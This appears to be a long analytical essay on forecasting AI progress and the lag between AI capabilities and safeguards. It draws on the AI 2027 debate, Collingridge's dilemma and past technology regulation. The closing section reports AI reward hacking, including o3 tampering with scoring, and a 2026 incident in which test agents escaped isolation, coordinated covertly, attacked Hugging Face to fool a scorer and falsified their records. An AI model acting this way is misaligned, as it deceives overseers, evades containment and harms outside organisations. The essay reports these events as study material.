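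The AI Futures Project's stronger argument is that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies are skilled users, face little regulation and can use a new model in their own research immediately. So a forecaster can accept all the figures for hospitals and law firms and still expect AI research to speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

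Attackers can also move faster than the average firm. The journalist Derek Thompson raised this problem in a May 2026 essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that AI's effects on jobs would be slow but thought its risks were abnormal. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their case for calm about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up, and the forty years that factories took to reorganise are not evidence about that.

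### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three contributors to *AI 2027*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans at virtually everything, and do so faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology before that point. They expect that when AI takes over one part of a job, people will move to another part, which then becomes the bottleneck. They also expect research to speed up, but not dramatically.

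Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. They don't expect this to happen, because they think AI can reach that level only through a long feedback loop with the real world. *AI 2027* forecasts that companies will get there by automating AI research, and its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

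The agreement is partly true by definition, since a system that does everything better than people leaves them no other work to move to. It is still useful because it shows that the two sides disagree about when and how past technologies stop being a good comparison. But the *AI 2027* authors think AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if the transition is long, which makes it harder to identify when the comparison fails.

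The statement also warns against using test scores as the signal. Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat full marks as weak evidence of real-world ability. The *AI 2027* team thinks some tests, such as the research tasks in RE-Bench, are an important sign of how close AI research is to being automated.

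In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the comparison with past technologies "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He and Kapoor had already acknowledged in a footnote to their September 2025 reply that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

### Has a technology improved itself before?

Technologies have long helped to build better versions of themselves. Around 1800 the engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut unusually accurate screws. An accurate screw guides a lathe's cutting tool, so toolmakers could use the new screws to make better lathes. Computer chips have improved in a similar way. In 1971 engineers drew the roughly 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor by hand. Today's designers arrange billions of transistors using software that runs on earlier chips.

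Better chips made better design tools possible, which made each engineer far more productive, but this feedback loop did not lead to explosive progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The industry had to hire many more people to maintain a steady pace.

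AI has had loops like this too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect its role to grow gradually, without any single moment when self-improvement begins. For years researchers have used programs known as AutoML to search for better designs and settings for AI models. Narayanan says a company could claim to have built a self-improving AI when it had built little more than this. At the other extreme, a self-improving AI might replace the creativity of the several hundred thousand people worldwide whose ideas go into AI systems. He thinks near-term systems could greatly improve qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, but that creativity is much harder to test and so harder to train.

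AI would differ from lathes and chips if it cut people's share of the work to nearly zero, which no earlier technology has done. As the previous section showed, any essential task left to people limits the speed of research, and that limit rises steeply as their share shrinks. Once no such task is left, only chips, experiments and the supply of ideas set the pace. Automating the last few percent of the work therefore matters more than all the automation before it.

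AI would also change where extra researchers come from, and economic historians have no comparable case to study. The chip industry drew its researchers from universities, which took years to train them, and anyone could count the new jobs and graduates. Extra AI systems that do research would come from more efficient software or more chips, and a company could add thousands without outsiders noticing.

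Adding researchers might not produce proportionally more new ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Chu and Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to break through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers have followed fashions before, and for decades most neglected the neural networks that now dominate the field. If AI systems learn which research problems to pursue from the existing literature, a million of them could all work on the same popular ideas. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen but sees little sign of it so far.

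The two sides also disagree about how much experience an AI system needs. In reply to the example of self-driving cars, the AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours. It concludes that the twenty-year loop reflected how inefficiently AI learns from data, which could improve. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners may be reusing skills that evolution gave them, such as balance. If so, AI may find it hard to learn from as little practice as a teenager needs, but it could still improve at tasks with plentiful data and quick feedback, which include much of AI research.

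### How often does progress jump?

Anyone can find a precedent for sudden or gradual change, so a fairer test looks at many technologies at once. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported on 37 trends, including ship size, building height and the time a message took to cross the Atlantic. For each new record, her group calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 120 units at once, that counted as a jump of 120 years.

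The researchers studied 37 trends and found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at once. Among them were the first nuclear weapons, the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. Such jumps do happen, but they are rare, and probably rarer than in this sample, because the researchers chose some of the trends after people suggested them as likely to contain a jump.

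The jumps also had very different consequences. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship. The 1858 cable failed within weeks, and there was no working replacement until the *Great Eastern* laid one in 1866. In both cases, the usual delay between a capability and its use persisted despite a huge advance. By contrast, the United States used a nuclear weapon on a city three weeks after the first test, because it had prepared the bombers, crews and targets while the scientists were still working. These cases are evidence for slow diffusion when users have to work out what a new capability is for, but they are much less reassuring when someone is already waiting to use it.

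The study has limited bearing on the intelligence explosion because the people who expect one do not predict this kind of jump. The AI Futures Project says its model contains no discontinuities, only curves that grow very fast, and adds that continuous change can still be dangerously steep. Periods when the growth rate itself rose are more relevant precedents.

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became nearly 300 times faster with farming, then 60 times faster again with industry. If a third speedup were as large as one of these, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

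Hanson uses history to argue that growth rates can change sharply. Someone in 1700 who judged by the previous few thousand years would have ruled out the industrial economy. But Hanson has only two transitions, and the early figures are rough estimates because nobody measured output in prehistory. This evidence can't establish that a third transition is coming, or that AI would cause it. It does show that the economy has grown at about its current rate only since around 1800.

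### How the choice of comparison sets the odds

A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes this dependence exact. Suppose that researchers have tried *n* times to achieve something and failed every time, and that a forecaster knows nothing else. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next *m* attempts all fail is a product in which most terms cancel:

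(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

If AI researchers have pursued a breakthrough without success since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and every year counts as one attempt, n is 70 and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. Counting in decades gives nearly the same answer, 1/9, or about 11%.

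But it may be better to count research effort than years, because a field with a few dozen researchers in 1960 made far fewer attempts a year than one with hundreds of thousands today. If effort doubles every ten years, the next decade will bring as much effort as all the years before it, so m equals n and the chance of success in that decade is about 50%. More generally, if effort grows steadily and doubles every T years, the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 2^(−10/T).

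| What the forecaster counts | Next ten years compared with the past | Chance of success in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 10 against 70 | 12% |
| Years since 2012, when neural networks took over the field | 10 against 14 | 40% |
| Research effort, doubling every 20 years | 0.4 times as much | 29% |
| Research effort, doubling every 10 years | the same amount | 50% |
| Research effort, doubling every 5 years | 3 times as much | 75% |

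All five rows apply the same rule to the same history of failure, but their answers range from 12% to 75%. The rule can't show which row is right, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and the rows use different definitions of an attempt.

Counting effort seems more sensible than counting years, but it can also give absurd results. Tadepalli estimates that research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth lasted a decade, the next ten years' effort would be more than 6,000 times all the effort so far, and the rule would make success all but certain. It would do the same for any other problem those researchers were working on, including those with no solution. Narayanan gives the example of predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, which chaos makes practically impossible however much effort goes into it. Later efforts may also achieve less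 than earlier ones as ideas get harder to find, which the uncertain value of r is meant to capture.

Automating research would affect forecasts based on research effort differently from those based on calendar years. Human research labour cannot grow 2.4-fold a year for a decade, because there are not enough people to hire. AI research labour might, at least for a while. Once that growth began, a forecaster who counts effort would need to revise the forecast at once, while one who counts calendar years would see nothing unusual. The argument that history misleads about AI is strongest when it concerns whether to measure past experience in years or in effort.

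The AI Futures Project compares AI with the early days of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" looked at how fast the virus was spreading and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" doubted it because the world usually changes slowly. Cowen noted that base rates are often the better guide, but the growthers were right. The project acknowledges that it picked a favourable case, and that people also panicked needlessly over Halley's Comet in 1910. The growthers had a measured growth rate and a mechanism that doctors understood. In AI research, the measurements are noisy, and the mechanism, AI improving AI, has so far been too weak to sustain itself.

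Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful reference class for an AI catastrophe, and consider estimates of its probability too subjective to guide policy. They can still consistently compare AI to electrification, because there are many past cases of technologies spreading and none of a machine escaping human control. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as possible to estimate. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Without a reference class, estimates of a risk are less certain, but the risk could still be large.

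### Where history still helps

Past technologies are most useful for forecasting how quickly AI will spread. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to change how organisations work, and the figures for 2026 suggest that AI is following the same pattern, even in software, where it has advanced furthest. The comparison applies to hospitals, courts, schools and ordinary firms, but not to AI companies that use their own models for research, or to attackers, who don't need institutional approval to use AI.

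For predicting AI's capabilities, earlier technologies mainly offer a warning about partial feedback loops, in which a technology helps to improve itself but people still do an essential part of the work. Machine tools and chips suggest that such loops can continue for decades without running away. Trends within AI are a better guide to the next year or two, but they too could fail if people's share of the research became very small.

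Harm is harder to forecast from precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call unpredictable social effects a hallmark of powerful technologies, from cars to social media. They mention that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a forecast in 2021 that was very accurate about the technology but, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. The science-fiction writers also did worse on society than on machines. Precedent can still suggest familiar dangers, such as fraud, accidents and companies that save money on safety, but it can't show which will come first.

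History is also a fair guide to how people respond to harm from technology, though not a reassuring one. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators stepped in after the damage. Stock markets likewise gained new circuit breakers, which halt trading during a crash, after the Flash Crash of 2010.

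Their account of computer security follows the same order. When worms began to spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could knock out leading shopping sites and search engines, and the attacks cost billions of dollars. Defenders eventually caught up through better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. They also adopted automated tools for finding flaws. Attackers could download these too, but defenders used them more effectively because they had fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that society can absorb such a shock without extraordinary controls. They add that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that US governments have done little to help.

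Nuclear weapons are the main case in which governments tried to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more countries. The effort took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and estimate that openly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. If they are right, defenders will have a few months to prepare for each new capability, far less time than any of the responses they describe took.

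## Why might harms take longer to foresee than capabilities take to build?

Developers can test what a new AI system does within days of training it, but they cannot test its harms in the same way, because those depend on who uses the system, for what purpose, and how other people react. By the time the harms are clear, millions of people may rely on the technology.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments could easily change its course but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed how people built and used cars at little cost, but nobody could have predicted smog. When the chemist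 Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, the city already depended on cars.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but few engage with the rest of his work. He thought people could deal with the dilemma without relying on better prediction, by choosing technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and by keeping alternatives available. From cases such as high-rise housing, nuclear power and the US space shuttle, he concluded that projects are hardest to correct when they take a long time to build, come in large units, cost a lot up front and depend on specialised infrastructure.

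AI only partly fits this description. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The data centres that run AI have all the features that worried Collingridge.

He also described how forecasts can make a technology harder to change. Electricity planners feared shortages more than waste, so they assumed demand would grow fast and built power stations to match. Consumers got used to plentiful power and demand rose, which seemed to prove the planners right. Companies that build data centres because they expect huge demand for AI could start a similar cycle.

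### Which risks have people managed well?

People can control some technological risks, so the dilemma is not literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety risks and concludes that rich democracies have managed many of them well. Regulators were often late, but they caught up when scientists already understood how the harm worked. They were late on car exhaust, for example, but the chemistry of the fumes stayed the same as engines changed.

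Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, has also done less damage than people feared. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and scientists expect roughly 4,000 more to die early from cancer. Pollution from American coal power killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. Engineers could not predict every way a reactor might fail, but they could add several layers of protection at a small number of sites, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. Still, a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

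The longest and most bitter disputes began when scientists discovered a new kind of harm. In the 1970s, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists needed time to check the claim, and the companies that made the gases had reason to dispute it. New kinds of harm therefore predict delay better than new technologies do.

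AI can cause both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of harm. Malicious software written by AI exploits the kinds of flaws that engineers have long known how to fix. Governments have far less experience with AI systems that deceive the people testing them, so they will probably respond to these more slowly. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, AI is also hard to control because the term covers many different activities. A rule about "AI" can easily restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

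### How far does a capability move while people react?

Wiener compared people who understand a machine too late to a driver who reacts too slowly. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* applies the same comparison to the pace of AI development ("x-risk" means existential risk). A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds its driver takes to touch the brakes. If an obstacle is 40 metres away, the car hits it at full speed, however good the brakes are. Likewise, a good safeguard does not help if the harm occurs before people can put it in place.

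The argument covers several kinds of speed, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. New AI systems are clearly arriving quickly, and AI agents can act faster than the people they replace. There is much less evidence that AI is speeding up the invention of other technologies, such as weapons, or that society is changing faster, since most firms are adopting AI at about the same pace as earlier technologies.

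If a measure of capability doubles every D months and a response takes R months, the measure grows by this factor before the safeguard is ready:

growth during the response = 2^(R/D)

Suppose it takes six months to notice a problem, six to agree on what to do, nine to build a safeguard and three to install it, for a total of 24 months. The table shows how much the measure has grown by the end of each stage. Doubling times of seven and four months are close to the long-run and recent rates for METR's time horizons, and twelve months represents a slowdown.

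| Stage completed | Months elapsed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 6 | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Agreeing | 12 | 2-fold | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Building | 21 | 3.4-fold | 8-fold | 38-fold |
| Installing | 24 | 4-fold | 11-fold | 64-fold |

With a four-month doubling time, the measure grows more during the last three months than during the first eighteen. Small delays at the end of a response therefore add a lot of growth, and shortening any stage by four months halves the total growth. To keep growth below tenfold, people would have to finish responding within about 23 months if the measure doubles every seven months, and within about 13 if it doubles every four.

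The danger depends more on whether a system's abilities pass the point at which a particular harm becomes possible than on how much they grow, so a system that can do 64-hour tasks is not 64 times as dangerous as one that can do one-hour tasks. Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 40 hours. A system that starts with a one-hour horizon would reach that length within two years if its horizon doubled every four months, but not if it doubled every seven. It would reach the length of a five-hour attack at either rate, and that of a 200-hour attack at neither. Even with a capable system, the attack would happen only if someone wanted to carry it out.

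The growth also matters more for some safeguards than for others. A software flaw, once fixed, stays fixed however capable the next model is, but a monitoring program designed to catch the mistakes of today's models may miss those of a model two years newer.

AI Impacts lists several objections to its own argument. Similar reasoning would give people cause to worry about many other technologies that turned out to be fairly safe. It is unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to humanity's survival so far, and a claim that humanity may die out needs very strong evidence. These objections are strongest against the prediction of extinction. The smaller claim, that some safeguards will arrive after the harms they are meant to prevent, requires only that some responses take longer than the time available.

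### Where does the time go?

Many harms appear only once people use a technology. Laboratory tests of a smartphone could not have shown how many drivers would look at one on the road. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research showing that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after it was widely released. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that the problem is worse where organisations keep adding AI to critical systems, because they may recognise a fault only after it has done serious damage.

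Specialists cannot easily make up for this by thinking ahead. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) writes that the leading AI models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated, such as the tendency of some models to reason their way around their own safety rules. He also took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which companies could safely let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from repairing computer systems to ensuring that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were not picturing the same future. Such differences make it hard for a group to agree on what to prepare for.

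An AI system's abilities can also exceed what a test can measure. In June 2026 METR reported three incompatible estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. When a test no longer gives clear results, people may take longer to notice that a system has become dangerous.

Safety is also harder to measure than capability. A single success shows that a system can do something, but no number of clean tests shows that it will never do harm. Suppose a system passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). So the tests give good reason to think only that the system fails less than about three times in a thousand. If it did a million tasks a day, it could still fail nearly 3,000 times daily.

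That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that AI systems may hide their misbehaviour, which could prevent researchers from telling whether safety is improving. If so, AI that does research could speed up work on capabilities, where success is easy to check, more than work on safety.

Laws take much longer than tests. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and some of its bans took effect in February 2025. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has since moved the earliest date to December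 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). That is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the rules.

The technology can change in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, which these rules do not cover.

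Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that hasty lawmaking can lead to restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies. One feared that early thresholds would hold back useful work and late ones would not help, which is Collingridge's dilemma as regulators face it. Another said that the more precisely a threshold defines a danger, the less it matches the one people worry about.

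Physical safeguards, such as vaccines, have to be tested and manufactured. The American company Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Even an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have brought it forward by only a few days. Better planning might have saved more time, because companies can run trials and prepare factories at the same time. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that the order of inventions matters, because models that can help make biological weapons may arrive before developers know how to prevent that use.

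People also need time to think. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which all the technological change from 1925 to 2025 happens in ten years and political events speed up to match. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

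The danger in Forethought's example is that technology speeds up while other things, such as human conversation, learning and the timetables of institutions, stay slow. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in less time. Forethought compares the mismatch to living through the century's inventions while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. The comparison assumes that AI speeds up technology tenfold, which nobody has yet observed, but a smaller speedup would cause a milder version of the same problem.

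In 17 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held with AI researchers, participants raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The count is weak evidence of how likely this is, because the sample leaned towards people already interested in the subject, and Field sorted the interviews into themes with no second person checking the results. One participant who worked at a leading AI company expected the change to be gradual enough for people to see it coming.

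### What happened after earlier warnings?

Foreseeing a harm has often done little to prevent it. The European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports (2001 and 2013) examine cases in which governments ignored or played down signs of danger. The table gives three well-known examples.

| Hazard | Early warning | Major response | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust | 1898: British factory inspectors report harm to workers | 1999: Britain bans the last type in common use | 101 |
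| Lead in petrol | 1924: American refinery workers die of lead poisoning | 1973: US government issues its first rules to cut lead in petrol | 49 |
| Gases that destroy the ozone layer | 1974: Molina and Rowland publish their theory | 1987: governments agree the Montreal Protocol | 13 |

In each case somebody had identified the danger long before governments acted, so better forecasts alone would not have eliminated the delay. Governments responded fastest to the ozone problem, partly because a few chemical companies made the gases and could develop substitutes. The most advanced AI also comes from a few companies, which should make it easier to control, but this advantage shrinks when others can download models that are nearly as good.

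Uncertainty can cause delay. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes research on fisheries where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch. Political pressure tends to push officials towards higher estimates, because the fleet profits now and the loss comes later. AI companies have a similar reason to favour optimistic readings of unclear safety test results.

The European Environment Agency knew how its cases of ignored warnings had ended when it chose them, so they cannot show how often warnings are right. Its second *Late lessons from early warnings* report tried to correct for this with a chapter on false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. The chapter examines 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. Only four were clear false alarms, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster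 risk.

The website Irish Environment lists the four false alarms as swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, and reports that about 30 of the other cases involved a real risk. False alarms can be expensive. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

Finding only four false alarms in 88 cases does not mean that 95% of warnings are right, because more than 50 of the cases were neither clear false alarms nor among the 30 or so real risks. Of the cases in those two groups, about one in eight was a false alarm. A critic writing for the Cambridge Network, a business group, also objects that the definition of a false alarm was too narrow. A case counted only if a government had acted to prevent the harm and the authors were highly confident that the risk was low. If campaigners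 raised a groundless fear and no government acted on it, it could not count.

The number suggests that critics often complain of overreaction without good evidence. But governments cannot use it to estimate how many warnings about AI will prove false, because the 88 cases came from complaints about regulation and mostly concerned health and the environment.

### Can people shorten the delay?

AI could speed up the response as well as the danger. In the 24-month example, suppose AI made noticing a problem and building a safeguard ten times faster. Those stages would shrink from 15 months to six weeks, and the whole response would take ten and a half months. With a four-month doubling time, the capability would grow about sixfold before the safeguard was in place, instead of 64-fold. But even if AI made those stages instant, people would still need nine months to agree on a plan and install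 the safeguard, and the capability would grow nearly fivefold in that time.

AI would help most where the equivalent of those nine months is short. For example, an engineer can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, although many organisations are slow to install it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that AI could also help people foresee harms by predicting when and how malicious groups might attack. If AI became good at such forecasts before it became good at helping to make weapons, defenders would gain an advantage at every later stage.

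Some companies hope AI will also solve the problem of its own safety. Anthropic, for example, has tested automated alignment researchers, AI systems that study how to make other AI systems act as people intend. Conitzer welcomes the help but calls full automation of this work "a contradiction in terms". Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did, and any flaw in that AI could carry over into everything it produced. He doubts people can get that step right without a clear picture of what might go wrong. His objection does not apply to AI that finds problems for people to check.

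Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues that society often has more warning than one might expect from the doubling times. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she points out that a new capability usually appears first in a few expensive systems and only later becomes cheap enough for many others to use. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, and thinks governments should use it to prepare instead of trying to stop the capability from spreading.

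How much a buffer helps depends on its length. If a dangerous capability spreads widely six months after it first appears and the safeguard takes 24 months, people are exposed for 18 months. Governments can use the buffer only if they know it has begun, and they may not know this if companies keep their best systems to themselves. A buffer delays misuse by outsiders but gives no protection when the danger comes from the company's own system. For example, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

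Others argue that people can foresee harms better through an organised process. One is the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a version of it to explore the future of AI regulation in Europe. Such panels can bring out disagreements early, but their members may also share a blind spot, as they did in the panels that underestimated AI test scores.

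In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar accepts that people predict the effects of technology badly. Some expected the internet to trap everyone in political echo chambers, and others expected fake content made by AI to destroy democracy by itself. He thinks these forecasters went wrong by trying to predict the whole outcome from the technology alone. He recommends asking which features of a system make a particular harm more likely, given existing institutions. For example, AI agents will enter an economy where a few large technology companies already control the main platforms, so agents could concentrate power further. Developers and regulators can act on that risk without knowing whether the harm will occur.

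Lazar's main example of success is the research on discrimination by algorithms. Researchers showed early on that software used in decisions about people could treat disadvantaged groups unfairly, and they proposed ways to prevent it. The harm has so far been smaller than their work might have suggested, and Lazar gives much of the credit to the warnings. He may be right, but the harm would also have been smaller than expected if the researchers had exaggerated the danger, and he doesn't give a way to tell which explanation is correct.

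Foresight of this kind is most useful if governments and companies decide beforehand how to respond. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that they draw up measures early and put them into effect as evidence appears. In the 24-month example, this would remove the six months of debate over what to do, so at the faster rate the capability would grow about 23-fold instead of 64-fold. However, they might prepare for the wrong harm.

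Lazar therefore limits his method to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from today's systems and institutions. He thinks even AI capable of transforming every part of society probably lies within this horizon, because the same companies are likely to build it from similar designs. But if AI systems take over the design of their successors, those designs could change quickly, and plans based on today's systems would go out of date sooner.

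## Which harms from AI were foreseen, and which were not?

Many warnings about AI are now old enough to compare with events. Some harms arrived much as described. For others, somebody had named the general danger decades earlier, but nobody had described the form it would take or the year it would come. Two widely feared harms, a flood of election fakes and biological attacks by novices, have not appeared so far. A few people foresaw emotional dependence on chatbots, although it looks like a harm that nobody predicted.

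Each interval below runs from the earliest clear warning to the first documented case of the harm. A warning counts as clear if it names both the harm and a way AI could cause it. The intervals are approximate because older warnings and unreported cases may exist.

### Harms that arrived much as described

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues). They considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so their warnings are easier to check than most. They expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech and to automate hacking.

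The first known fraud with synthetic speech came 13 months later. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer claimed that software produced the voice, so this case is less certain than later ones. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and the other colleagues were all fake.

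Automated hacking took much longer. In February 2024 Fang and colleagues reported, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, that agents built on language models could break into test sites without human help. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described a spying campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. There were about 30 targets, and only a few break-ins succeeded.

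The extortion case came seven and a half years after the 2018 warning. Brundage and colleagues had said only that such attacks were plausible within five years, so their forecast was not clearly wrong. But a company that had prepared for such an attack in 2023 would have been more than two years early.

### Old dangers in new forms

A system trained to maximise a score may find a way to raise the score without doing the job. Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example of an imagined cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore switches off its own camera. Six months later, OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. The boat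 crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

The game harmed nobody, and for years such cheating looked like a nuisance for researchers. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, sometimes by tampering with the scoring. In July 2026, ten years after *Concrete Problems*, agents trying to cheat on a test attacked another company.

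OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone in a closed environment. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

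Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, whose model of AI timelines had underestimated algorithmic progress, had argued since 2022 that AI systems trained by the usual methods might try to take over. But in a separate post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she listed five things she had got wrong even after the attack was public.

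- She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had launched several others, when in fact hundreds of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had formed teams.
- She had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" for one another were probably a misunderstanding, but the main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files.
- She had expected the agents to be stealing answers. They already had a way to get the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the automated scorer.
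- Agents often helped others when it did nothing for their own task. Some gave up their own chance of passing to test an idea for the group.
- The agents put great effort into falsifying their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though most were small and fairly obvious tests.

This is the clearest case of people foreseeing a general danger but not the form it took. Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, because it would think so much faster than its guards that it would eventually persuade them to let it out. The agents of 2026 were not superhuman and did not need to persuade a guard.

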